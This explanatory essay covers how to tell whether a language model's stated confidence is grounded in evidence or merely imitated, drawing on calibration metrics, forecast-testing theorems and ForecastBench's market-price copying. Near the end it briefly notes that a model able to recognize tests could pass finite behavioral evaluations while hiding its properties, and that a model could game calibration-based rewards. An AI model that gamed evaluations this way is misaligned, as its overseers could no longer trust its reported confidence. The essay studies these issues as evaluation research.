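# Telling Grounded Model Confidence from Imitated Confidence When the Stated Numbers Match

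## Two ways a model can arrive at the same stated probability

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a user asks how sure it is of an answer, it usually writes a number or a label, such as "80%" or "fairly likely". Researchers call this verbal, verbalized or stated confidence. Asking for it is popular because it takes one extra line in the prompt and works with any commercial model, including those whose inner workings are private. A user can then act on the answers with high numbers and double-check the rest.

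A model may write 80% because the evidence in front of it supports the answer about that strongly (grounded confidence), or because people tend to put such a figure after an answer of that kind (imitated confidence). The two look the same on the page, and an imitated number can still fit the facts.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems, then asked whether it had only learned simple cues, such as giving a low number for sums with large integers. They concluded that such cues could not explain the whole result, but noted that a model could do well by imitating a person whose confidence is reliable, without sharing that person's beliefs. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested five models that had no such special training. Most of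 the stated numbers fell between 80% and 100%, and the team suggested that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) asserts that models have learned how people express confidence, "not how often they are right when they do", while *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) treats this as a question for experiment.

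### How the number gets onto the page

A model writes "80" by the same procedure it uses to write "Paris", without reading the number from a separate measure of confidence. At each step, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) point out in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* that the 80% the reader sees is different from the probability the model gave to writing "80". For example, a model might give "80" a probability of 0.4 and "90" a probability of 0.35, but the reader couldn't tell from the answer that the choice was close.

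It is less clear what information the model uses to make that choice. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) describe two possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* The model might compute its confidence only when asked for a number, or it might form an assessment while processing the answer and store it for later. Their experiments, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B, favored the second possibility. The stored signal also explained differences in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not.

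Researchers have three other common ways of measuring a model's confidence that don't rely on a written number. One is the answer probability, which the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. It is easy to compute with access to the model, but it depends on wording as well as truth, so "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them even though they make the same claim. A false sentence can also get a high probability, such as "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows," in which, as Xiong and colleagues note, each word follows naturally from the last.

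Sampling consensus estimates a model's confidence without relying on how the model words it. The evaluator asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and calculates the share of answers that match the one being tested. If seven of ten match, the consensus is 0.7.

The third reading, P(True), comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The model proposes an answer. The evaluator then shows it the question and the proposed answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and records the probability the model gives to "(A)". The values were poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50% when the prompt had no worked examples, but they became fairly reliable with twenty. For the largest model (52 billion parameters), answers that scored above 50% in the twenty-example setting were far more often right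 than the rest.

An evaluator can't treat one of these measures as the model's real confidence and check the written number against it, because the measures can behave differently. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared P(True) with stated confidence in the same dialogues. P(True) was good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, barely changed when the question was repeated, and shifted mainly when the model was contradicted. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it followed the length of the conversation rather than the evidence.

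### The measures, and two models that tie on all of them

Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the claims are true, so that about 80% of claims stated with 80% confidence are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25.

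Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well a model's stated probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC ignores calibration, so a model that states 20% for every right answer and 10% for every wrong one scores a perfect 1.

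Two hypothetical models, G and I, answer the same ten diagnostic questions, each with a patient's file attached. They give the same ten diagnoses, state a probability of 80% for each, and get eight right. Model G bases each probability on the patient's file, and the files happen to support their diagnoses about equally well. Model I writes 80% after almost any medical answer. Both models have an ECE of zero. Both have a Brier score of 0.16, the average of 0.04 for each of the eight correct answers and 0.64 for each of the two wrong ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.5, because every answer has the same stated probability.

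No statistic computed from the two records can tell G and I apart, because the records are identical line by line. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) proposes pairing stated confidence with graded outcomes to determine whether it tracks a model's uncertainty or is only a "stylistic prior". The records for G and I already contain that pairing, so this test does not distinguish them.

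### Where an 80% can come from

Ideally, a model bases its stated probability on evidence about the case at hand, such as a lab result in the file, the paragraph that contains the answer, or whether a step in the proof is valid.

A second source is the model's own internal state, which counts as grounding if it tracks whether the answer is right. Researchers disagree about how far models have such a state to draw on. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, put 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. When it answered without reasoning first, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above guessing. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, this rose to 0.80, and a second model that saw only the reasoning could reconstruct much the same confidence. They concluded that the model had no hidden estimate to report and had to try out alternatives in its written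 reasoning. This conclusion seems too strong even for their own data, since the AUROC without reasoning was 0.66 on the factual questions alone. In the tests by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma reached 0.71, also with its reasoning suppressed.

A model can also base its stated probability on how hard the question would look to anyone. Most people and most models struggle with long multiplications and obscure dates, so a low number is often appropriate for them. Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern about their own work. A model that has learned to predict which questions it can answer may have learned only which questions are hard for everyone, and nothing about its own knowledge. Its number is easy to mistake for a grounded one because it varies sensibly from question to question, but it would not change if someone added the answer or a misleading document to the prompt.

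A model can also copy a probability from its context. Lin and colleagues report that when the prompt contained a fixed set of worked examples, GPT-3 tended to repeat the confidence given in the most recent one. A model could just as easily copy a figure from a retrieved article or the user's message.

The last source is habit of speech. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) show in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that people's expressions of confidence depend on more than probability. Speakers hedge to be polite, hedge more with a boss or a parent, sound surer when they want to persuade, and round their figures. A model trained on such text learns which phrases follow which, but doesn't have the speakers' social reasons for choosing them. Several of these sources may contribute to one number, so "grounded" and "imitated" describe the ends of a range.

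### Grounding is about what would have happened otherwise

G and I differ in how each would have behaved with a different file. Work on introspection, which studies whether models can report on their own internal states, uses the same idea. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls a self-report grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. An accurate report can still be ungrounded, since a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, simply because its training included that description. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same criterion. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give an example that plainly lacks the causal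 link, in which Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then reported that it had read the poem aloud several times.

Stated confidence is grounded if it would change when the evidence for this case changed, or when an internal state that tracks the evidence changed. A number that drifts just because a conversation gets longer is not grounded. The direction and size of the change matter too. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026), which studies models that read medical images, swaps the image for a real one that fits the same question but has a different answer, then checks whether confidence in the original answer falls. Li and colleagues also require confidence to change by as much as the chance of a correct answer does.

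Grounding and calibration can occur in any combination. Li and colleagues describe a patient who has been tired for two months and looks iron deficient until further blood tests reveal celiac disease. Suppose models diagnose many such patients, half from the history alone and half from the history and the blood tests. Suppose also that their diagnoses are right 65% of the time with the history alone and 95% of the time with the tests. The table gives invented figures for four models.

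| Model | Number on history alone | Number with blood tests | Calibrated? | Grounded? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 65% | 95% | yes | yes | 0.138 |
| I | 80% | 80% | yes | no | 0.160 |
| G, but 20 points too low | 45% | 75% | no | yes | 0.178 |
| I, with a habit of writing 95% | 95% | 95% | no | no | 0.183 |

Model I is calibrated because 80% of all its diagnoses are right. It has a better Brier score than the model in the third row, whose numbers follow the evidence perfectly but are too low. Adding 20 points to every number turns the third model into G, but no rescaling can do that for I because it gives the same number in both situations.

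Li and colleagues prove the general point. The squared gap between confidence and the true chance of success, averaged over all versions of each problem, is exactly the sum of the error in each problem's average and the error in tracking changes between versions. Calibration does not limit the second error. For model I, the first is zero and the second is 0.0225, which is its entire deficit against G.

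AUROC separates G from I in this example, at 0.73 against 0.5, but only because I is a crude imitator. A subtler imitator could give every version of a problem the average success rate across that problem's versions. It would be calibrated and would rank easy problems above hard ones, but its stated probability would still not depend on the blood tests.

Real systems resemble the two miscalibrated rows. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia to predict whether it knew an answer. Its predicted probability rose when they supplied a relevant source or a helpful hint, as a grounded one should, but it was often much too low on other kinds of task. For the bottom row, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. Overconfidence by itself does not prove imitation.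 Across models from six leading laboratories, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that 120 of 167 wrong answers had a confidence above 80%. A model that ignores the evidence could produce this result, but so could one that follows the evidence and sets every number too high.

### Is matching to similar cases a kind of evidence?

One may object that all this is unfair to model I. Forecasters are often told to look at how similar cases turned out before they get absorbed in the details of their own, and the advice is good, since people who plan from the details alone tend to be too optimistic. There is theory behind it as well. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, begin with a physician who has to give a prognosis. They show that if her beliefs after pooling two sets of records are always a weighted average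 of what each set alone would have led her to believe, then her probability must take the form

p = Σ sᵢpᵢ / Σ sᵢ

where pᵢ is the belief that past case i alone would induce and sᵢ is its similarity to the present patient. If that is a respectable way to reach 80%, then a model that has absorbed millions of cases and answers from the general pattern seems to be doing the respectable thing.

This is partly right, since Model I's 80% is informative and a reader who knew nothing else about the patients would be reasonable to adopt it. But the physician's formula also takes the individual patient into account. If the blood test comes back positive for celiac disease, she gives more statistical weight to past patients who had the disease, and her prognosis changes. Her method is grounded even though it relies entirely on past cases. Model I weights those cases the same way whatever the patient's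 file contains. The test is whether the number also responds to the particulars of this case, and a forecaster can pass it with or without using past cases.

Legal philosophers discuss a close parallel. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), Enoch, Spectre and Fisher consider two versions of a case in which a bus causes harm. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company runs about 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the eyewitness evidence but are reluctant to accept the market share, although the probabilities match. In *Sense and “Sensitivity”* (2015), Enoch and Fisher attribute this reluctance to the market-share evidence's lack of what they call sensitivity. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would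 probably have said something else, but the market share would have been the same. Whether or not this difference should settle a lawsuit, it is also the difference between G and I.

The reply does not settle how specific to the case a number has to be. To estimate the risk that an aircraft will crash, one can count crashes among all aircraft, among aircraft of that make, or among those that one airline has flown in the past ten years. These groups give different estimates, and there is no general rule for choosing the right one. Similarly, a model's confidence may respond to a patient's age but not to her blood tests, so anyone who calls that confidence grounded has to specify which evidence it is grounded in.

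## What a record of forecasts and outcomes can and cannot prove

The usual way to check a model's confidence is to score a record of its stated probabilities and their outcomes. Since the 1980s, economists and statisticians have studied what such a record can prove, mostly using weather forecasters as their example, and much of what they found applies to language models.

### Equal numbers give equal scores

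Any two models that give the same answers with the same stated probabilities will tie, as models G and I do. Adding questions doesn't break the tie as long as the numbers still match.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, write the Brier score as the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. They sort the forecasts into bins, one for each number the forecaster used. The calibration score is the average squared gap between a bin's number and how often the event happened in that bin. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within the bins, and it is low when the forecaster has put similar cases together. Models G and I each have a single bin at 80%, with eight right answers out of ten. Both therefore have a calibration score of zero, and their Brier score equals their refinement score, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

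Two forecasters whose numbers match only on average are much easier to tell apart. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) describes weather that has an 80% chance of staying the same the next day. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A second forecaster knows just as much but blurs these forecasts to 60% and 40%, and a third exaggerates them to 100% and 0%. The table gives their scores on the paper's ten-day example, in which it rains on five days, and adds a fourth forecaster who always says 50%. AUROC here compares the forecasts for rainy days with those for dry days.

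| Forecaster | Average forecast | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful (80% or 20%) | 50% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Blurred (60% or 40%) | 50% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Exaggerated (100% or 0%) | 50% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Three of the four forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but their AUROCs differ. The fourth, who exaggerates, fails a calibration test but has a better Brier score than the blurred forecaster, because exaggeration doesn't change how the days are sorted.

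Foster and Hart conclude that a tester looking for expertise should use the Brier score rather than calibration alone. This is good advice, but a poor refinement score doesn't prove ignorance. The blurred forecaster knows the weather as well as the truthful one. And if the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, nobody can expect a long-run Brier score better than 0.25, so the expert ties with everyone who says 50%. A good refinement score proves that the numbers carry information about the outcomes, but that information may come from how hard each question looks rather than from the evidence in the file.

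### Calibration without knowledge

*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) traces the problem with using calibration to test expertise to two results. In 1982, Philip Dawid showed that a forecaster who knows the process behind the data will eventually be calibrated, so it is fair to expect calibration from an expert. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about that process can also be calibrated, whatever the outcomes, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

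The randomness is essential. Suppose the forecaster follows a fixed rule, and an adversary who knows the rule makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. The adversary can't do this if the forecaster picks the number at random and the adversary has to choose the weather without seeing it.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that a suitable lottery exists. It treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker", who picks each day's weather and remembers all past weather and forecasts. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could work out each day's chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest number on a fixed grid. Over enough days, the frequency of rain on the days she announced a given number would settle close to that number. So for every rainmaker strategy,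 the forecaster has a reply that keeps her calibrated.

Hart then applies John von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a finite game where both players may randomize, if a player has a reply to each of the opponent's strategies that achieves a certain score, that player also has a single strategy that achieves the score against all of them. This inference is valid under these conditions but not in general. Every child has a mother, for example, but no woman is the mother of all children. According to Hart, journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper many times on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after their technical report.

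The proof also shows that after N³ days the forecaster can guarantee an expected average gap of at most 1/N between her forecasts and the frequencies. That means 1,000 days for a gap of 10 percentage points and 8,000 days for a gap of 5. This gap is the ECE with one bin for each number she uses. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) shows how to turn good enough bounds for a related game into a forecaster whose error shrinks faster. Hart's argument proves only that the strategy exists, but other researchers have written explicit procedures, some of which Foster and Hart describe as extremely simple.

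A forecaster who does have knowledge can become calibrated just as mechanically. Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the frequency of the event on the earlier days that had the same forecast. If it rained on 40% of the days when the forecaster said 70%, the next 70% becomes 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration score, without any understanding of the weather. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes more generally that calibration alone "cannot distinguish true expertise from uninformative procedures".

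### Stricter tests have the same weakness

Calibration is only one test, and a tester might look for a cleverer one. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that this won't work for a very wide class of tests. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, give a general version of his result, which needs a few definitions:

- A theory assigns a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. It therefore yields a forecast of the next outcome after any history.
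- A paradigm is the set of theories that the tester treats as possible.
- A prequential test uses only the outcomes that happened and the forecasts made along the way. It is finite if the verdict depends on a fixed number of periods.
- A test accepts the true process with probability 1 − ε if a forecaster who announces the true theory passes at least that often, whichever theory in the paradigm is true.
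- A test is ε-manipulable if a forecaster can draw a theory from some fixed lottery and pass with a probability above 1 − ε, again whichever theory is true.

Their Proposition 1 concerns paradigms that are convex and compact, which roughly means they contain all mixtures and limits of their members. For these paradigms, a finite prequential test that accepts the true process with probability 1 − ε is (ε + δ)-manipulable for every δ above zero. For example, if real experts pass a test at least 95% of the time, a forecaster who knows nothing has a strategy that passes more than 94.9% of the time.

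The proof has the same shape as Hart's. Let F(ζ, μ) be the chance of passing when the forecaster uses lottery ζ and the true theory is μ. A forecaster who knew μ could simply announce it and pass with a probability of at least 1 − ε. A minimax theorem due to Ky Fan then allows the order of the two choices to change:

sup_ζ min_μ F(ζ, μ) = min_μ sup_ζ F(ζ, μ) ≥ 1 − ε

The forecaster can guarantee the left side, or a value as close to it as she likes, without knowing μ. The tester gives her a way to pass by promising not to fail an honest expert, whatever the truth is.

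The result assumes that the forecaster knows the test in advance and designs the lottery to pass it. Olszewski and Sandroni show that picking a prequential test at random doesn't help the tester if the forecaster knows the odds. They also mention two earlier findings that favor the tester. No single lottery passes all such tests, and Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra built a prequential test that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate. The proof of Proposition 1 shows that the lottery exists but gives no method for building it, so a forecaster may be unable to use it in practice.

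### Forecasts for histories that did not happen

*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) lists the known ways around these results: relax the requirements on the test, assume more about the process, or compare several forecasters. The most useful relaxation for language models is to drop the prequential restriction, so that the tester can also use forecasts for histories that never occurred.

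Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test of this kind. The forecaster gives the tester a complete theory before any data arrive. The tester fixes a list of infinite sequences such that any possible finite run of early outcomes is the beginning of at least one of them. For each whole number k, she defines a neighborhood of the i-th sequence on the list, made up of all sequences that share its first t outcomes. She chooses t large enough that, under the theory, the neighborhood without the listed sequence itself has a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i). The probabilities for the whole list then add up to at most 1/2^k. She rejects the theory if the actual sequence isn't on the list but, for every k, falls into at least one of the neighborhoods.

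Because 1/2^k shrinks to zero, a true theory passes with probability one. But the neighborhoods reach into every part of the space of sequences, so any lottery over theories is certain to fail on a set of sequences that is large in a topological sense. To choose t, the tester must know what the theory would forecast along the listed sequences, nearly all of which never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an uninformed forecaster is likely to fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth.

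A language model with fixed weights already amounts to a complete theory, because anyone can get its forecast for any possible history, such as a file in which the blood test came back negative. A human forecaster can't write out all those forecasts. G and I both state 80% on the ten files in the record. They state different numbers on altered files, but a prequential test can't use those numbers. This is the formal case for experiments that change the input and measure how the stated confidence moves, though it doesn't settle which changes an evaluator should make.

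*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) comes even closer to the problem of matching numbers. In its model, an expert and a charlatan can hold the same belief, but only the expert can find out more before reporting. The contract offered to both pays a fixed sum, requires them to guess the least likely outcome, and penalizes them if it occurs.

One of their examples has two possible outcomes and two possible models, each of which gives its own outcome a 75% chance. A pilot study points to the correct model 75% of the time. Suppose the payment is $45, the penalty is $100, and the charlatan and the expert both start out thinking the models equally likely. The charlatan will pay the penalty half the time, for an expected loss of $5, and should decline. The expert can run the study and name the outcome it makes less likely, which lowers the chance of the penalty to 37.5%. The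 expected gain is $7.50 before the cost of the study, so the expert should accept if the study costs less than that.

Before the study, both would have said 50%. They differ in how new evidence would change that number, and grounded confidence differs from imitated confidence in the same way. The contract doesn't deter every charlatan, though. A charlatan who is certain that one of the models is correct faces only a 25% chance of the penalty and will sign. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter charlatans regardless of their beliefs.

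### Stronger assumptions and rival forecasters

Making stronger assumptions about the process helps the tester only when the data are unlimited. Suppose everyone knows that each day's outcome is an independent toss of the same biased coin. The tester can then require the forecaster to give the same probability every day and compare it with the long-run frequency. Someone who is guessing will almost certainly give the wrong probability.

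Sandroni and Shmaya extend this to exchangeable processes, in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Such a process behaves like a coin whose bias was drawn at random before the first toss. A tester can learn the bias from an infinite run of outcomes, and can learn from the forecasts made along the way which distribution of biases the forecaster was assuming. Sandroni and Shmaya use both to build a test that an uninformed forecaster can't manipulate. Manipulation becomes possible again with any finite amount of data, or if the process is unrestricted, even with infinite data. Benchmarks are finite, and their questions are unlikely to behave like tosses of one coin, so this test is of little use for evaluating a language model.

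Comparing forecasters is more practical. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein for two forecasters, one who knows the true process and one who knows nothing. Either the test identifies the informed forecaster, or the two make similar forecasts anyway. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, develop a related test that gives the first forecaster a rank of f / (f + g), where f and g are the probabilities that the first and second forecasters gave to the whole sequence of observed outcomes.

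The test works well on the patients with suspected celiac disease. Suppose there are 40, 20 with only a history and 20 with blood tests, and both models get 13 of the first group and 19 of the second right. Model G gave 65% for the first group and 95% for the second, while model I gave 80% for every patient. The actual results were about 22 times as likely under G's forecasts as under I's, so G's rank is 0.96. On the original ten files, where both models always gave 80%, f and g are equal and the rank is 0.5. Kavaler and Smorodinsky point out that any test that doesn't depend on the forecasters' names must give 0.5 when the forecasts are identical.

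Comparing two forecasters can also reveal gaps in each one's forecasts. In an example from *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026), a period is divided into three equal stretches. It rains on two thirds of the days in the first and last stretches and never in the middle one. One expert forecasts a 1/3 chance of rain in the first two stretches and 2/3 in the last. The other forecasts 2/3 in the first stretch and 1/3 in the last two. Both are calibrated, yet it never rains on the days when both say 1/3. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a cross-calibration test that looks for this by checking the frequency of rain for each combination of forecasts. For G and I the only combination is 80% and 80%, so the test reduces to ordinary calibration.

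*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) proposes a contract that pays each expert the amount by which their Brier score beats a rival's, plus a small bonus. An uninformed expert who judges the contract by its worst case will decline it, even if there is only one event to forecast, because the rival might know the truth. But two uninformed experts who give identical forecasts always tie and collect the bonus. Forecasting contests, which rank entrants on the same questions, have the same limitation, since they can separate entrants only where their forecasts differ.

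### Four levels of access

The results so far concern what a tester does with a record. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask what changes when the tester has more than a record. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files together with outcomes, which are either the real ones or fakes that the program generated by tossing a coin weighted by its own prediction. The program passes if the board can't tell real outcomes from fakes. Formally, for every checking procedure A in some chosen class,

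|Pr[A(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε

where i is a patient, o* is the real outcome, õ is the fake one, and A returns 1 or 0. Dwork and colleagues define four versions, which differ in what else A can use.

| Level | What the board has besides files and outcomes | Can it separate G from I on files where they match? |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | No |
| Sample access | The program's prediction for each file | No |
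| Oracle access | Its predictions for any other files the board submits | Yes |
| Code access | The program itself | Yes |

With no access to predictions, the board can check only whether they are right on average within each group of patients it can identify, such as women over 60. Sample access lets it check calibration within each group, which improves on an overall calibration score. In the celiac example, model I says 80% for everyone, although its diagnoses are right 95% of the time among patients with blood tests. It therefore fails when the board checks those patients separately, but the board has to think of that group first. If G and I state the same number for every file in the sample, no choice of groups will distinguish them.

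With oracle access, the board can submit queries to the program, such as a patient's file with one test result changed, and see what it predicts. Dwork and colleagues show that the benefit of this access comes from choosing queries in response to the case at hand. If the board must submit all its queries before it sees the case, and keeps only a short summary of the answers, a suitable collection of equally simple checks with sample access can do just as well.

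Dwork and colleagues also show that queries can make the board's checks much harder to pass. With sample access, a program never has to be much more complex than the checks it faces, however complicated the real process is. With queries, the board can use the program's answers to easy problems to check its answers to harder ones. Their example is counting cliques, groups of points in a network that are all connected to each other. Counts of small cliques help to verify counts of larger ones, so even a board with little computing power can run demanding checks. If clique counting is as hard as most researchers believe, then in some cases no program of modest complexity can pass. They conclude that auditors of risk-prediction programs, such as those that courts use, should be able to query the programs and not just read their past predictions.

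Code access adds the program's internal workings, which for a language model are its weights and activations. But a program can pass every efficient check at any of the four levels and still differ from the true probabilities. The levels also concern how well predictions fit outcomes, so they don't by themselves establish where a number came from, though they do show which evidence could. A published table of results gives an evaluator sample access at most, while anyone who can send prompts to a model has oracle access to its stated confidence.

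### Models that are not trying to pass

The theorems about manipulation describe a forecaster who knows the test and tries to beat it, which is usually not the position of a language model answering a list of questions. Most of the strategies above also require the forecaster to see each outcome before making the next forecast, and a model that answers benchmark questions one at a time isn't shown the outcomes.

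This doesn't rescue calibration as a test of grounding, because a model can be calibrated without any strategy at all, as model I is.

A good record is stronger evidence than the theorems suggest, because an imitating model isn't choosing its forecasts to pass the test. The theorems show that no finite prequential test is guaranteed to catch an uninformed forecaster, but an evaluator can settle for evidence that shifts the odds. To take invented figures, suppose she thinks a model is equally likely to be grounded or imitating, and expects a grounded model to be calibrated in an unfamiliar field 60% of the time and an imitating one 10% of the time. If the model turns out to be calibrated there, the probability that it is grounded rises from 50% to 86%. Unfamiliar material makes a better test because habits of speech that fit medical questions have no particular reason to fit questions about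 shipping insurance.

That reasoning is weaker if a model can recognize a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that finite behavioral tests can't identify such a model's hidden properties. They can only narrow it down to a class of models that behave alike during testing.

Training can also produce the forecasts a strategist would choose, even if the model intends nothing. If developers reward a model for its calibration score, or keep the best-calibrated of twenty versions, they select for whatever produces good scores. Rewarding the Brier score is safer, because a model can improve the refinement part of that score by using the evidence in each file. But if the type of question already predicts success almost as well as the file does, reading the file adds little reward, and a model may learn to state the usual success rate for that type.

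## Forecasting contests and the problem of copied market prices

Forecasting benchmarks provide the clearest real case of equal numbers with different sources. Many of their questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens. If a $1 contract costs 80 cents, the traders as a group treat the event as about 80% likely. A system may then report 80% because it studied the evidence or because it repeated the price.

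### Why repeating the price scores well

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares language models with human forecasters. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as stock prices or counts of riots. The other half are "market questions", such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, which come from four forecasting platforms. On the tournament leaderboard, which allows any method, the prompt includes the platform's own probability (its "price") for each market question, usually from ten days before the forecast is due.

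Entrants answer different sets of questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. On a market question the adjusted score is

(p − y)² − (m − y)²

where p is the entrant's forecast, m is the market price on the day the forecast is due, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Suppose the price is 80% and the event happens. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, which beats the market, and a forecast of 60% scores 0.12, which loses to it. A forecast equal to m scores zero whatever happens.

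In *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis of 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the market. Dominus describes this as losing to the price they saw, but the test uses the price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news. A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who submits the older price unchanged, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than that.

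A copied price does respond to evidence indirectly, because traders react to news and move the price. A user who only wants a good forecast may not care whether the model or the traders weighed the evidence. But a model that copies the price would give the same number if the evidence in its prompt changed and the price did not, and it has no price to copy for a question that nobody is trading.

### The dispute of July 2026

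On July 16, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considered this significant because such questions often require judgment about one-off events.

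The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it. The institute also warned that its superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so it had to use statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, published *Not So Fast* eight days later. It objected that the institute was comparing improving machines with a two-year-old snapshot of people who had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It also complained that nobody had checked whether the top systems were forecasting independently or just aggregating market prices. As evidence, it cited a correlation of 0.994 between one model's forecasts and the prices in its prompts. It also cited a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the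 market and, by its own account, "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

The figure of 0.994 is real, but Bastani and colleagues reported it in October 2025, before the dispute, and for a different system, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. It led all other models on market questions, including several newer ones, and Bastani and colleagues themselves attributed this to copying. Their result is strong evidence about GPT-4.5 but no evidence about Cassi's system.

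### What a correlation of 0.994 leaves open

With a correlation of 0.994, a straight-line function of the price accounts for almost 99% of the variance in the forecasts. This is not conclusive evidence of copying, because good forecasters also tend to agree with the market, especially when the answer is nearly settled. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

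Suppose half the market prices are 2% or 98%, in equal numbers, and the rest are spread evenly between 10% and 90%. A forecaster who matches the market on the first half and typically differs from it by 10 points on the second still has a correlation of about 0.98 with the market prices. GPT-4.5's 26 exact matches are harder to explain as independent agreement than a high correlation is.

Even when a forecast exactly matches the market price, the match doesn't show how the forecaster arrived at the number. Superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." That person may have weighed the evidence and arrived at 36%, or may have just seen no reason to disagree with the market.

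ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without, so the price's effect can be measured directly rather than inferred from a correlation. Dominus compared 30 such pairs of runs, and the price improved the score in 29 of them. The table shows typical results on the benchmark's index, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives 50 to a forecaster who always says 50%.

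| Forecaster, August 2026 | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| A copy of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| A copy of the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

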